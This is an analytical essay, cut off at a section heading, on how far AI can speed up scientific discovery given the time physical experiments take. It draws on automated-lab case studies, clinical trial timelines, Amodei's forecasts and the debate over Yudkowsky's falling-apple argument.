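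In *Agentic AI integrated with scientific knowledge*, Brunnsåker, Gower and colleagues (2026) started with about 60,000 recorded facts about yeast. A logic program searched these for patterns, such as a group of mutant strains that all tolerate lithium poorly. A statistical model then linked the patterns to the levels of amino acids in the cells. This produced 1,933 hypotheses. The team tested the most common type, which predicted how an amino acid would affect the yeast's resistance to a chemical stress. Language models designed the experiments and turned them into instructions for the machines.

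In a typical experiment, the robot grew yeast with a harmful substance, with an amino acid, with both, and with neither. It also tested a different amino acid as a control, to check that any effect was specific to the first. For example, caffeine cut growth by about half. Adding the amino acid arginine made caffeine considerably more harmful, as the system had predicted, though arginine did little damage by itself.

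The system ran new experiments on seven hypotheses from its original list. For two, the amino acid changed the yeast's resistance in the predicted direction and the control showed that the effect was specific. For the others, the effect was absent, was opposite to the prediction, or also appeared with the control.

One of the failures concerned formic acid, which is toxic to yeast. The amino acid glutamate was supposed to make the yeast more sensitive to the acid, but it had the opposite effect, and the control helped the yeast even more. The robot had also measured many other chemicals inside the cells, so the software could check which best predicted growth in formic acid. It picked aminoadipate, the highest-ranked one that the laboratory had in stock. In the next experiment, aminoadipate partly protected the yeast, by about 7% for each millimole per litre. Brunnsåker and colleagues say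 nobody had shown this before.

The original list of 1,933 hypotheses covered only the standard amino acids that make up proteins, which don't include aminoadipate, so no fixed design drawn from that list could have included this experiment. But this is only one follow-up, and the effect is modest. Aminoadipate and formic acid are also each highly toxic to yeast, which makes their combined effect harder to interpret. Brunnsåker and colleagues did not compare the series with a larger first round, which might have found other effects of the same size.

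The system also used existing data to avoid an experiment. One hypothesis predicted that proline, another amino acid, would make yeast more sensitive to formic acid. Proline had been the control in the aminoadipate experiment, so the database already had results that went against the hypothesis. The system could therefore give it a low priority without growing any more cells.

People still prepared solutions, moved some plates, checked the experiments for safety, and carried files between machines that were not on the same network. The language models did less than the paper's title might suggest. The hypotheses came from the logic program and the statistics, and Brunnsåker and colleagues say fixed rules could have replaced the language models in some steps.

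### A false improvement at Google

The value of a follow-up experiment depends on the quality of the result it builds on. In October 2026, Google Research's *Grounding AI agents in biological reality* reported that AI agents using laboratory robots had found proteins that bind tightly to cancer targets. The agents repeatedly designed molecules, tested them and revised the designs.

One of the searches involved myoglobin, an oxygen-storing protein found in muscle. 张 (Zhang, 2026), in *AI智能体自主完成湿实验室闭环测试*, a Chinese news report on Google's work, writes that the system found a molecule that seemed better, but a control showed that it was not really recognising its target. The system then changed its rule for designing molecules, and the next round gave better results, though Zhang doesn't say by how much.

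Without the control, the system would have kept improving a false signal and moved further from a useful molecule with each round. Feedback helped, but perhaps less than it appears, because an experimenter who had included the control in the first batch would have learned the same thing a round earlier. Only the new design rule depended on seeing the result first. Google has not published a comparison with a fixed design for this search.

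New molecules that bind to cancer targets would be closer to a discovery than a cheaper recipe is, but they are still far from being drugs. Google describes the system as a research prototype, according to Zhang, and people still review the molecules, check the plans and supervise the robots.

### Finding faults with coloured water

The agents used a system called VERID, which keeps an up-to-date model of the robot's workbench, including how much liquid is in every well. Before the robot moves, VERID simulates the agents' instructions and rejects any that can't work. In one test, an agent tried to lower eight pipette tips into a trough at once. The row of tips was 72.0 millimetres across and the trough was 71.2 millimetres long, so VERID blocked the move and the agent used seven tips.

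*Semantic Representation for Agentic Self-Play in Automated Laboratories* (Delley, Coller and colleagues, 2026) tested VERID with food dye and water, which are cheap and easy to measure. The agent mixed the dye using only tips 1 to 7, which led to a puzzling result when it then took samples with all eight. The eighth sample was much paler than the rest, and the obvious explanation was that tip 8 was faulty.

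The agent designed a controlled comparison, mixing the dye with tips 2 to 8 instead and leaving tip 1 dry. This time the sample from tip 1 was pale and the one from tip 8 was not. The pale samples had the correct amount of dye. Mixing had left dye inside the other tips, and this dye washed into their samples, raising the amount by about 40%. Repeating the original measurement would have given the same misleading result.

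In another test, the agent needed human help to dilute dyes correctly. It was supposed to halve the concentration of each dye at every step, but for three of the four dyes it was dividing it by only about 1.4 or 1.5. The agent suspected poor mixing, which was partly right. A person watching the video saw that the pipette tips were also touching the bottom of the wells, which blocked some of the tips. After the agent raised the tips and changed how it mixed, each step divided the concentration by 1.92 to 1.99.

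### The same plate, with and without feedback

Delley and colleagues also ran the comparison that the other projects lack. They gave an agent four mixtures, each containing two of four dyes, and asked it to work out what was in them. The agent had one plate, a limited number of pipette tips and an ordinary colour camera. The problem is hard because the camera measures only red, green and blue, and some pairs of dyes look nearly identical in those three channels.

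One version of the agent had to choose all its experiments at the start, while another had the same supplies but could look at its results between rounds. A separate instrument measured the true mixtures and scored the agents' answers. In the table, a lower score means a smaller error, and zero is perfect.

| Challenge | All experiments chosen at the start | Experiments chosen in several rounds |
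|---|---|---|
| 1 | 205 | 85 |
| 2A | 142 | 307 |
| 2B, with notes from 2A | 162 | 58 |

With feedback, the error fell by more than half in two challenges and more than doubled in the third. The average error was 170 without feedback and 150 with it, but three pairs of runs are far too few to tell this difference from luck. The mixtures also varied in difficulty.

The failure in challenge 2A shows how an adaptive design can go wrong. When the agent was unsure about a mixture, it added small drops of concentrated dye to see how the colour changed. The drops were too small for the robot to measure accurately, and the colour was so strong that it overloaded the camera's red channel. The agent's error rose from 247 to 307 over four rounds. It worked out the cause from disagreements between its measurements and its own model, and wrote down limits for future use, but by then it had used up the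 plate.

The agents in challenge 2B received notes from their predecessors about the equipment but not about the contents of the mixtures. When given feedback, the agent used its first round for a rough survey and reached an error of 137. For the second round, it picked the most likely pairs of dyes for each mixture and prepared them at several dilutions to compare the colours over a whole range. The second round corrected a wrong answer from the first and reduced the error to 58.

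The agent without feedback did slightly worse than its predecessor, even with notes. It had to prepare its comparison samples before it knew which pairs of dyes it would need to tell apart, and it made each sample at only one concentration.

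## What sets the pace of a physical round?

A physical round involves deciding what to test, making or buying the materials, running the experiment, measuring the outcome and interpreting it. AI can often do the first and last steps in minutes, but the physical steps in between can take anything from hours to years. A camera can read a plate of coloured water as soon as a robot has mixed it, but most experiments take much longer to produce a result.

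### Six rounds in 84 days

Suppose a project needs six rounds, each with 2 days of thought and 12 days of laboratory work. It will take 84 days. The table shows how much different improvements would help.

| Improvement | Rounds | Thought per round (days) | Laboratory work per round (days) | Total (days) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6 | 2 | 12 | 84 |
| Instant thought | 6 | 0 | 12 | 72 |
| Half as many rounds | 3 | 2 | 12 | 42 |
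| Instant thought and half as many rounds | 3 | 0 | 12 | 36 |
| Laboratory work twice as fast | 6 | 2 | 6 | 48 |
| All of these | 3 | 0 | 6 | 18 |

As in the gene search, better choices save more time than faster ones, and taking longer over each choice can even shorten the total time. A machine that spent three days on each choice, and so needed five rounds instead of six, would finish in 75 days. If it chose instantly but slightly worse and needed a seventh round, the work would take 84 days, which saves no time.

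However well the AI chooses experiments, a project that needs even one takes at least 12 days unless the laboratory work itself speeds up.

Beal (2015), in *Bridging the Gap*, applied similar arithmetic to the engineering of living cells and estimated the total time as

$$T = \frac{H}{\mathbb{E}[\Delta H]} \times T_{\text{round}},$$

where $H$ is the initial uncertainty about which design will work, in bits, and $\mathbb{E}[\Delta H]$ is the expected information gain per round. Robots can shorten $T_{\text{round}}$. More informative experiments raise the expected gain, and a better prior lowers $H$.

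### How long each part takes

In drug chemistry, most of a round is spent making and testing molecules. Williams, Pickett and colleagues (2026), in *Query Matters*, estimate that a new molecule takes about six reaction steps to make. They allow a day for each step and a week for testing, which adds up to at least 13 days. They call a day per step a significant underestimate when chemists have to work out the route. A researcher's blog post, *Toward Accelerating DMT Cycle with AI*, gives longer industry estimates of 2 days for design, 21 for making the molecule and 10 for testing it, so design takes 6% of the 33 days. The post also describes designing a nanobody, a small antibody-like protein, in ten minutes, while a round of screening takes two to three weeks.

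Biologists often have to wait for cells to grow. McCarty writes in *Levers for Biological Progress* that cloning (copying a piece of DNA and inserting it into cells) takes up to a week and comes before almost every experiment in molecular biology. The bacterium *E. coli* divides about every 20 minutes in good conditions, and human cells divide about once a day. Growing one cell into a million takes 20 doublings, which is about seven hours for *E. coli* and nearly three weeks for human cells.

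Some rounds are needed just to get an experiment to work. Malina explains in *The Magic of Fast Feedback Loops* that if a cell culture fails to grow, finding the reason can take several experiments of a few days each, and each may rule out only one possible cause. A software engineer with a similar problem can start testing explanations within minutes. Malina estimates that a full round of work with mice takes two to four weeks or more.

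*Which experimental factors govern successful animal-to-human translation in multiple sclerosis drug development?* found a median of four years between a drug's first animal study and its first trial in patients with multiple sclerosis, and a median of nine years between the first animal study and approval.

Trials in people usually have three phases. Phase I mainly tests safety, Phase II looks for early signs that the drug works, and Phase III tests it on a large group. *Valuation of Medical Innovation in Orphan Diseases* gives durations of 2.3, 3.6 and 3.3 years for these phases, based on data from 2011 to 2020, plus 1.3 years for regulators to review the results. A successful drug therefore goes through about three rounds in a decade. The total dropped to 8.9 years in 2024 but rose to 10 in 2025, according to Applied Clinical Trials' *Clinical Trials Day and the Changing Equation of R&D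 Success* (2026).

Decisions take far more time in clinical trials than in a chemistry laboratory. *Global Trends in R&D 2025* (2025), by IQVIA, a company that runs clinical trials, found that gaps between trials typically add 17 months. The IQVIA Institute's *Global R&D Trends 2026* (2026) reports that these gaps have since grown by three months. Applied Clinical Trials attributes the gaps to late decisions, poorly matched resources and teams that are not ready for the next phase. AI could help with some of these problems. *AI Could Reshape Clinical Trials—and the Business of Pharma* (Perrigo, 2026) describes Formation Bio, a company that is trying to use AI to speed up trials.

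Institutions have sped up before. *Analysis of US Food and Drug Administration new drug and biologic approvals* found that the agency's median review time fell from 26.6 months before a 1992 reform to 9.9 months in the decade to 2022. Special programmes for promising drugs may also help. In *Clinical development and marketing application review times for novel orphan-designated drugs*, rare-disease drugs in such programmes took 7.2 years to develop, compared with 8.2 years for the others, although the two groups may have differed in other ways.

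### Designing a molecule and making it

So far, AI has mostly sped up design, which was already the short part of the round. Coley uses the term "execution gap" for the difficulty of turning designs into real molecules and test results. Many molecules take months or years to make. When chemists make an AI's top-scoring designs, the molecules often perform worse than predicted.

The gap exists partly because AI-written recipes leave out details that a machine needs. Coley compares them to the instructions children write in a classroom exercise for a robot to make a peanut butter and jelly sandwich. As a graduate student, Coley worked on a robotic system that made drug molecules using AI-designed reactions, but it succeeded only within narrow limits. Robots have trouble with sticky powders, thick liquids and delicate intermediate products. Coley thinks progress will require more detailed recipes,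 better sensors and software that can adapt when a step fails.

Automation already helps with much of the work of making a compound. *Accelerating compound synthesis in drug discovery* describes tools for planning a synthesis, finding ingredients, setting up and monitoring reactions, and purifying and identifying the products. It still calls synthesis a significant bottleneck, especially for complex molecules.

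Another way to narrow the gap is to design only molecules that are practical to make. *AI‐Driven Synthesis in Medicinal Chemistry* gives the example of INS018_055, a drug candidate whose developers combined AI design with strict filters for ease of synthesis. In a 30-month project, they made fewer than 80 compounds and had a candidate for Phase II trials. The paper calls this a 92% to 98% reduction, which implies that a traditional project would have made 1,000 to 4,000 compounds. It also cautions that such savings depend on the project. The filters may also exclude the best molecule if it is hard to make.

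### When an automated laboratory stops

At the A-Lab, robots work through the night without people. According to Scientific American's *The lab never sleeps. Can the science keep up?*, the work halts when a rack jams, a sample spills or an ingredient runs out, and the robots can't always restart it. A sleeping graduate student then gets an email and a Slack message, logs in from bed, looks through the laboratory's cameras and tries to fix the problem.

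Even rare faults matter when a run has many steps. If an overnight run has 50 steps and each works 99% of the time, the whole run finishes without help only about 61% of the time. Raising the reliability of each step to 99.9% would increase this to 95%.

Contamination can be harder to notice than a halted robot. McCarty quotes Sam Rodriques, a co-founder of FutureHouse, on a project that kept failing at a London laboratory. After six months, the team discovered that a chemical from a rubber gasket was leaking into the cell cultures and interfering with a reaction. Rodriques argues that to catch this, a robot would need to pick up the dish and notice an oily film that shouldn't be there. Without that ability, a closed-loop laboratory could run hundreds of contaminated experiments and treat every result as evidence about biology.

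The A-Lab still works roughly 100 times as fast as a human researcher, according to Scientific American. Using a robot doesn't shorten the time a powder needs in the furnace, so much of this advantage probably comes from working all night and processing many samples at once.

### What can go faster, and at what cost

Robots can shorten the time between steps more than the steps themselves. Beal estimated in 2015 that even the fastest tests outside living cells would make rounds only about ten times faster than with ordinary cell cultures, because molecules still need time to react. Running tests in parallel offered much more room for improvement. One person could prepare around 100 designs per round, a robotic system around 10,000, and specialised screening methods between a million and a billion.

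Larger batches give the experimenter fewer chances to learn between experiments, but in some searches this does little harm. Williams and colleagues simulated a search for molecules that fit a particular protein, using a computer estimate of the fit in place of a laboratory test. They tested 1,500 molecules, either in 150 rounds of ten or in 30 rounds of 50, and the results were about equally good. At 13 days a round, the smaller batches would take 1,950 days and the larger ones 390, if the laboratory could make 50 molecules as quickly as ten.

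However, some problems are too large for any realistic batch. Beal gives the example of engineering a cell to make five enzymes, with ten options for each of two DNA sequences that control how much of each enzyme the cell makes. These options and the possible arrangements of the genes give 38 trillion designs. If only one works, testing ten billion designs chosen arbitrarily gains 0.0004 bits of information, whereas finding which of the ten options is right for one control sequence of one enzyme gains 3.3 bits. With three enzymes, there are fewer than 100 million designs, and a screen could test them all.

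Smaller tests make large batches practical. Recursion, a drug company in Salt Lake City, can run up to 2.2 million experiments a week on plates the size of an index card, each with 1,536 wells, according to Scientific American. But small volumes are harder to measure out accurately, as GPT-5's protein experiments and the tests with food dye showed. Cells in a well are also a poor substitute for a patient, so the results of a faster test may be less useful.

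Laboratories can also get more information from each round without making it shorter. The A-Lab is installing a furnace system that tracks reactions as they happen. Previously, researchers could see only what went in and what came out. Mahajan, in *AI After Drug Development*, describes a similar change at Recursion. The company used to stain its cells with dyes, which usually required killing them first. It now photographs unstained cells and can follow the same ones over hours, days or weeks.

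The largest time savings could come from measuring something that changes early instead of waiting for the outcome that matters. Doctors call such a measurement a surrogate endpoint. A trial of an osteoporosis drug might measure bone density, for example, instead of waiting for patients to break bones.

Suppose a surrogate trial takes six months but is wrong 20% of the time, while a trial that is always correct takes four years. Each surrogate trial of a yes/no question yields at most 0.28 bits, but eight of them fit into four years and could yield up to 2.2 bits, compared with at most one bit from the reliable trial. This advantage requires the errors to be independent. A drug that made bones denser but no stronger would pass every bone-density trial, and repeating the trial would only add false confidence.

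Showing that a surrogate is reliable can itself take years. Teslo's *AI Won't Automatically Accelerate Clinical Trials* describes a 12-year effort to have bone density accepted as a surrogate in osteoporosis trials. The data were scattered among companies, and none had much reason to pay for a measure its competitors could also use. Several companies now hope AI can find early signs of success in conditions such as Alzheimer's disease, where trials can take decades to reach their main endpoint. Mahajan, who works for a company that applies AI to cancer trials, finds the idea logical but says it has not clearly produced results yet.

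### Growth, ageing and side effects

Biologists can sometimes avoid slow growth by switching to an organism that grows faster. McCarty suggests *Vibrio natriegens*, a bacterium that doubles every 9.4 minutes, less than half the time *E. coli* needs. This works when the cells are only a tool for copying DNA, but it doesn't help someone studying how a human brain changes over 20 years.

Osteoporosis trials show how slow an experiment can be even when researchers make good predictions. Rats whose ovaries have been removed lose bone much as women do after menopause, and tests on them are a good predictor of which drugs will work. According to Teslo, 83.7% of Phase III osteoporosis trials succeed, compared with 57.8% for all diseases. But fractures are infrequent, so a trial needs 10,000 to 16,000 people and lasts three to five years. It costs between $500 million and $1 billion, and only two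 drug candidates remain in late-stage trials. A very good AI model of another disease might likewise raise the success rate without shortening the trials.

Enrolling more patients can shorten a trial if the event being studied is rare, but not if it takes a long time to appear. Suppose a side effect affects one person in 10,000 each year. A trial needs about 30,000 patient-years to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one case. It could follow 10,000 people for three years or 30,000 people for one. But if the side effect appears only after five years of treatment, a one-year trial will miss it no matter how many people take part. Ageing is an extreme case, because showing that a drug extends life could mean following people for decades.

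### A century of biology in a decade

Amodei, in *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), accepts much of the argument about physical delays but still predicts an enormous acceleration. The essay imagines millions of copies of an AI that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields, works 10 to 100 times as fast as a person and can direct laboratory work. It then lists five factors that would limit what this intelligence could do:

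- the speed of the outside world, including experiments that must follow one another
- a lack of data
- the complexity of some systems, which makes them unpredictable
- constraints from people, such as laws and habits
- the laws of physics

Amodei nevertheless forecasts 50 to 100 years of biological progress in 5 to 10 years, mainly because a small number of discoveries, perhaps one a year, account for more than half of that progress. Many are tools, such as CRISPR. Amodei thinks these discoveries could come at least ten times as fast with more talent, because the same researchers often make several of them and many could have been made years earlier. For example, biologists had known about CRISPR in bacteria since the 1980s but took another 25 years to turn it into a gene-editing tool.

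That example is weaker than it looks, because some of those years went into necessary experiments. Biologists did not show until 2007 that CRISPR protects bacteria from viruses. A brilliant reader in 1990 might have guessed this, but would still have needed to test it.

Amodei's argument allows individual discoveries to be slow, because researchers could work on many at once. Suppose each takes at least two years of laboratory work. With enough laboratories, 50 independent discoveries could all be finished in two years, but a chain of five, each depending on the last, would take at least ten. Amodei believes most important discoveries are independent. Some experiments do build on one another, however, and a single year would leave too little time for them, so the essay does not predict a century of progress that quickly.

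Amodei expects clinical trials to shrink to about a year per drug. He argues that many are slow because the drugs barely work, and that regulators move faster on highly effective treatments, as when they approved the mRNA COVID vaccines in nine months. Part of this follows from statistics, since the number of patients needed to detect an effect falls with the square of its size. A drug that works twice as well needs a quarter as many patients. Enrolling patients took an average of 16.3 months in 2025, according to Applied Clinical Trials. At the same rate of recruitment, enrolling a quarter as many would take about four months.

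But a stronger effect doesn't always shorten the time after enrolment. Teslo argues that a similar remark by Amodei, in a later interview, confuses a trial's chance of success with its speed. Doctors still have to wait for the outcome, and companies still have to satisfy regulators. Teslo also says that better AI models of human disease need data from people, which come from trials. To get those data sooner, Teslo recommends that the US copy Australia, where most early trials need approval from an ethics committee but not from the regulator.

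Early industry figures fit Teslo's distinction. Roland (2026), in *IQVIA Institute's Global R&D Trends 2026 Report Finds Credible Signal*, reports that 75% of Phase I trials succeeded in AI-enabled programmes at small drug companies, well above the rate for similar programmes without AI. Phase II success rates were about the same in both groups. Overall development times across the industry rose in the same year. The AI group was small, and its drugs came from early, relatively modest AI systems, so the figures provide little evidence about the far more capable machine that Amodei imagines.

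Biologists still can't reliably predict whether a plant gene will produce a working protein in *E. coli* without trying it. In a reply to the essay, McCarty therefore calls for faster and cheaper experiments first, to provide the data that better AI models would need. Amodei expects AI to help with this too, by inventing new ways to measure and experiment.

The forecast is more plausible for laboratory tools than for treatments of slow diseases. Ten years allows about 280 successive rounds of 13 days, but only two or three osteoporosis trials. This limit applies directly to Amodei's prediction that AI could double the human lifespan. He suggests that the most important requirement may be a reliable early measure of ageing, one that a treatment can improve only by slowing ageing itself.

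### Why mathematics moved faster

AI systems solved several famous open problems in mathematics in 2026. These successes are poor evidence about how fast AI will advance medicine, because a computer can check a formal proof without a laboratory. Zitnik (2026), in *Closing the Loop in AI-Driven Biomedical Discovery*, points out that AI methods in mathematics can generate and score many candidates because each check uses almost no resources. In biomedicine, feedback is sparse, late and noisy, and each test is "slow, costly, and partially informative".

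A search can succeed with mostly wrong proposals if each one can be checked quickly. Suppose one candidate in 100,000 is right. A program that checks one per second will find about 11 correct answers in 13 days. A chemistry laboratory that tests ten candidates every 13 days would need 10,000 rounds on average to find one, which would take more than 350 years. The laboratory needs much better proposals, or results that help it improve them.

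*Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), a survey of AI systems for research, found that only nine of the systems it reviewed fully closed the loop by its criteria, and seven of those relied on checks a computer could carry out. Independent physical experiments had confirmed the results of just one, CAMEO, a materials system built before modern language models.

Late results also make it harder to learn from experience, because a researcher may not know which of many earlier decisions led to the outcome. *Beyond Fixed Representations* (2026) separates this problem from the harder one of judging a new concept whose value no existing test can measure. The harder problem also arises in mathematics, where a computer can confirm within seconds that a theorem is true, but mathematicians may need years to find out whether a new definition is useful.

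## Could a far more capable AI manage with few experiments or none?

A laboratory that can test only ten candidates at a time needs good proposals, and a far more capable AI might supply them. Some writers go further and expect that physical experiments would hardly slow such an AI. They often make three claims without distinguishing them: that the AI would need fewer experiments because it would learn more from each result, that it would sometimes need none because existing observations or a simulation would give the answer, and that it would find faster ways to experiment.

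In the formula $T = R \times (c + p)$, the number of rounds $R$ falls if the AI needs fewer experiments and is zero if it needs none. Faster experiments shorten $p$, the time it takes to run each round.

### Three frames of a falling apple

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent writer on the dangers of AI, has made the boldest claim about doing without experiments. In his 2008 short story *That Alien Message*, people in a world where the average IQ is 140 see stars brighten and dim, one each second. The flickers carry a message of 4,194,304 bits, which takes about a month and a half to arrive. From this and later messages, people work out the physics of the senders' universe and eventually outwit the senders, who think more slowly.

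Yudkowsky argues that even Einstein used data very inefficiently. He says a "Bayesian superintelligence, hooked up to a webcam" would consider general relativity, Einstein's theory of gravity, by the time it saw the third frame of a falling apple, though it might still think Newton's theory more likely.

The standard behind this claim is Solomonoff induction, an ideal method of reasoning that no real computer can carry out in full. It considers every hypothesis that a computer program can express, gives a program of $L$ bits a prior of roughly $2^{-L}$, and updates by Bayes' rule. If a law of physics takes 3,000 bits to write down, about 3,000 bits of evidence in its favour would make up for its low prior. An uncompressed webcam frame of 640 by 480 pixels holds over 7 million bits. A yes/no experiment yields at most one bit, which can't be expected to rule out more than half of the remaining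 probability. Yudkowsky accepts this limit but thinks human science comes nowhere near it.

The plot supports a weaker conclusion than the moral, because the characters need few observations but more than one round of them. After the first message, the world's best minds think for ten years and are left with two leading theories. The first 128 bits of the second message rule out one of them, and the third message forces a major revision of the other.

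### What the frames leave open

A computational physicist who writes as titotal examined the apple claim in detail. Titotal takes the claim to mean that the superintelligence would consider Newton's theory probable after three frames, and give general relativity a decent chance after one frame of an apple and one of some grass.

titotal grants that the first few frames would reveal a lot. If the apple turns slightly between two frames, markings near its middle shift more than those near its edge, and some vanish on one side while others appear on the other. A machine could infer from this that the apple is a solid object in three dimensions. A third frame gives an acceleration. If the apple's heights in three frames are $x_1$, $x_2$ and $x_3$, and the time between frames is $\Delta t$, then

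$$a = \frac{x_3 - 2x_2 + x_1}{\Delta t^2}.$$

Any three heights fit some constant acceleration, so the fourth frame is the first that can test whether the acceleration is constant. Later frames soon add almost nothing. As titotal points out, a 400-megapixel camera with its lens cap on records little more than a toy camera would.

The frames also don't show why the apple accelerates. At least five explanations fit:

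- masses attract one another
- the ground exerts a constant force on everything
- some unseen property, like electric charge, draws objects to the ground
- the camera is on an accelerating spaceship
- objects naturally accelerate unless something stops them

The first explanation is correct, but it requires an object outside the picture that is about $10^{25}$ times as heavy as the apple. One commenter replied that anyone who had thought of attraction between masses could reasonably guess there was a planet below. That makes Newton's theory a sensible candidate, but the frames still give it no advantage over the others.

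Filming two apples wouldn't help. If each weighs 100 grams and they are half a metre apart, the gravitational force between them is about $2.7 \times 10^{-12}$ newtons. With nothing else acting on them, each would move little more than a billionth of a metre in ten seconds. titotal's figure is about ten times smaller because of an arithmetic error, but the conclusion stands, since a gentle breeze pushes on an apple with billions of times the gravitational force. Henry Cavendish needed 160-kilogram balls, a very sensitive balance and an enclosure to keep out draughts to measure the attraction between objects in a laboratory.

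In Newton's theory, gravity also weakens with the square of distance. Over a one-metre fall, this changes the apple's acceleration by about three parts in ten million, far too little for a webcam to detect. General relativity's predictions for the apple differ from Newton's by roughly one part in a billion, which is even harder to detect.

The evidence that separated the two theories came from astronomy. Mercury's orbit turns about a hundredth of a degree per century more than Newton's theory predicts, and astronomers found this only through many decades of precise measurements. Light that grazes the Sun bends by about a two-thousandth of a degree, twice what a Newtonian calculation gives, and astronomers had to photograph stars during a total eclipse to check this.

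titotal concludes that a superintelligence could get from the historical observations to the laws of physics far faster than people did, but not without those observations. This rejects the claim about needing no experiments and is compatible with the claim about needing fewer.

### Listing a theory and confirming it

The best objection in the comments was that titotal had refuted something Yudkowsky didn't say. Yudkowsky claimed only that the machine would have general relativity under consideration, not that it would believe it. Bayes' rule shows how different these are. For two theories $A$ and $B$ and data $D$,

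$$\frac{P(A \mid D)}{P(B \mid D)} = \frac{P(A)}{P(B)} \times \frac{P(D \mid A)}{P(D \mid B)}.$$

If both theories predict the same pixels, the last fraction is 1, and the odds stay equal to the prior odds. The ranking then depends on which theory is simpler.

Some commenters argued that Einstein's equation is very short in the right notation and would seem natural to a machine that had explored the mathematics of curved spaces. titotal answered that Newton's law has fewer symbols, and that a programmer simulating a falling apple would use a constant acceleration instead of either theory. A commenter objected, correctly, that a law that is short to state can still take a lot of computing to apply. Another noted that a full hypothesis must also explain how the law leads to this particular picture, including the planet, apple and camera. That description may be far longer than the law, so a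 machine that selects for short descriptions might choose a worse law with a simpler link to the pixels.

Yudkowsky's claim is quite plausible if it means only that a machine could list general relativity as a hypothesis, but it then has little bearing on how many experiments discovery takes. A machine could do that before seeing any frames, by exploring mathematics. A chemist can likewise list a thousand possible drugs, but needs the laboratory to find out which works.

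*Wouldn't a superintelligence be slowed down* argues that becoming confident in a hypothesis often takes little more information than noticing it in the first place. The arithmetic supports this. Singling out one law from $2^{3000}$ equally likely ones takes 3,000 bits, while moving from even odds to 1,000 to 1 takes only ten more. But those ten bits have to come from an observation on which the remaining theories disagree, which more film of the apple would not provide.

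Sometimes that observation is already on record. *Won't AIs be limited by their ability to design and run experiments?*, a page on the website for Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues that physicists could have accepted general relativity without waiting for the 1919 eclipse, because it already explained Mercury's orbit. On this view, scientists insist on new data mainly to protect themselves from hindsight and wishful thinking. Under Bayes' rule, evidence counts the same whether it is old or new. A machine could also guard against hindsight by hiding part of the old data from itself. People in Yudkowsky's story do this when they show students the first 32 rows of a message and check the students' theories against the other 224.

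Einstein's own record is a more mixed example. The website says the theory went eight years without a test, but the finished theory was tested less than four years after he completed it. The eight years count from 1911, when Einstein published an earlier prediction that light would bend by only half the correct amount. An expedition set out to test that prediction at an eclipse in 1914, but the First World War stopped it. If it had succeeded, its photographs would have contradicted Einstein. He did reach the right answer in 1915 through old data and hard thinking, but only after confidently reaching a wrong one.

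### Trading thought for tests

If Anyone Builds It says that even very fast thinkers must sometimes wait for results, but it describes several ways to wait less. Some reduce the number of experiments. A researcher can measure many things at once and spend more effort untangling the data, as designers of space probes do because they can't easily launch another. TasteVal provides some support for this claim, since Claude Opus 5.5 matched the best human experts there with less than half the experimental computing time.

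Other methods make experiments faster. The website suggests engineering a single bacterium to produce every drug a researcher wants to test, instead of ordering the drugs one by one. It also cites the Human Genome Project, which finished two years early and $300 million under its $3 billion budget. Better methods and equipment allowed the project to map most of the genome in its last two years. This is good evidence that clever people can speed up measurement, but the researchers still had to sequence the genome rather than deduce it from theory.

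A third method is to skip the test and prepare for every likely answer. According to the website, GPS satellites carried two clocks, one corrected for relativity and one not, so they would work either way. This is practical when there is one open question. With ten independent yes/no questions there are 1,024 combinations, and building a device that works in all of them may be harder than running the experiments.

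*Wouldn't a superintelligence be slowed down* adds that a machine could survey many possible technologies and develop whichever needs the least experimentation. Human engineers already do this when they build from familiar parts, but a machine that could consider more options could do it better. This works best when the goal is flexible. Many designs could supply cheap energy, but there are far fewer ways to find out whether a drug prevents fractures over five years.

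### When a simulation can replace an experiment

A simulation can replace an experiment if researchers know the governing laws, have the computing power to run it, and can measure the starting conditions accurately enough. The table applies these three conditions to four problems.

| Problem | Laws known | Computation affordable | Starting conditions measurable |
|---|---|---|---|
| The state of light that an optical arrangement produces | Yes | Yes | Yes |
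| The exact quantum behaviour of a large molecule | Yes | No | Often |
| The weather on a given day next month | Yes | Yes | Not accurately enough |
| A cell's response to a new drug | In part | No | In part |

Melvin's optical experiment worked because it met all three conditions. The second condition can fail for large molecules. One equation from quantum theory governs nearly all of chemistry, but describing just 28 electrons exactly, on a grid with ten points in each direction, takes $10^{84}$ numbers, more than there are atoms in the observable universe.

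Chemists therefore use approximations. The computing time grows with the cube of the number of electrons for a common one, and with the fourth power for a more accurate one. Suppose that for 100 electrons the first takes a minute and the second takes 100 minutes. For 10,000 electrons, the first would then take about two years and the second about 19,000 years.

A far more capable AI might well find better approximations, as human chemists keep doing, and it could check some of them against slower, more accurate calculations without a laboratory. Nobody knows how far this could go. The amount of computation an exact solution needs doesn't set the limit, because a designer rarely needs an exact solution.

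Duraisamy (2025), in *Active Inference AI Systems for Scientific Discovery*, argues that AI will always need feedback from the physical world, partly because simulations introduce their own biases. The argument also relies on Gödel's theorem that any consistent formal system rich enough for arithmetic leaves some truths unproved. This is a weak reason because the theorem is about proof, and scientists need only strong evidence. Duraisamy argues more convincingly that passive observation doesn't show what happens when somebody changes the system. However, the literature records a huge number of past interventions, including well over a thousand CRISPR screens, so although somebody has to run experiments, a particular question may not need a new one.

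### Limits from chaos

The third condition can fail even when the measurements are superb. Heninger and Johnson (2023), in *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience*, discuss chaotic systems, in which small uncertainties grow exponentially. If the initial error is $\delta_0$, the error after time $t$ is roughly

$$\delta(t) = \delta_0\, e^{\lambda t},$$

where $\lambda$ measures how fast errors grow. The time until the error reaches some unacceptable size $\Delta$ is therefore

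$$t^* = \frac{1}{\lambda}\ln\frac{\Delta}{\delta_0}.$$

When errors grow exponentially, even much better measurements extend a forecast only slightly. If errors double every day, making the first measurement a thousand times more accurate adds about ten days to the forecast, and a million times more accurate adds only about twenty. Heninger and Johnson wrote that weather simulations become worse than historical averages after about ten days. Quantum effects also limit how accurate any measurement can be, so some predictions are impossible at any level of intelligence.

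Many useful predictions are still possible. A forecaster who can't say whether it will rain on a given day next year can still say how often it rains in that season. Heninger and Johnson note that even such statistics can be unpredictable if they shift chaotically over time or depend on how the system started. They think parts of human behaviour are probably unpredictable for this reason, but they call the evidence about the brain as a whole unsettled.

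Chaos is a stronger argument against perfect foresight than against managing with fewer experiments. It limits forecasts of a particular system, not knowledge of the laws behind it. Engineers can often choose a design that isn't chaotic, or measure a system as it runs and correct it, as a pilot does in turbulence. Such correction requires feedback during use, but this may be much faster than repeated rounds of laboratory experiments.

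### From protein shapes to nanomachines

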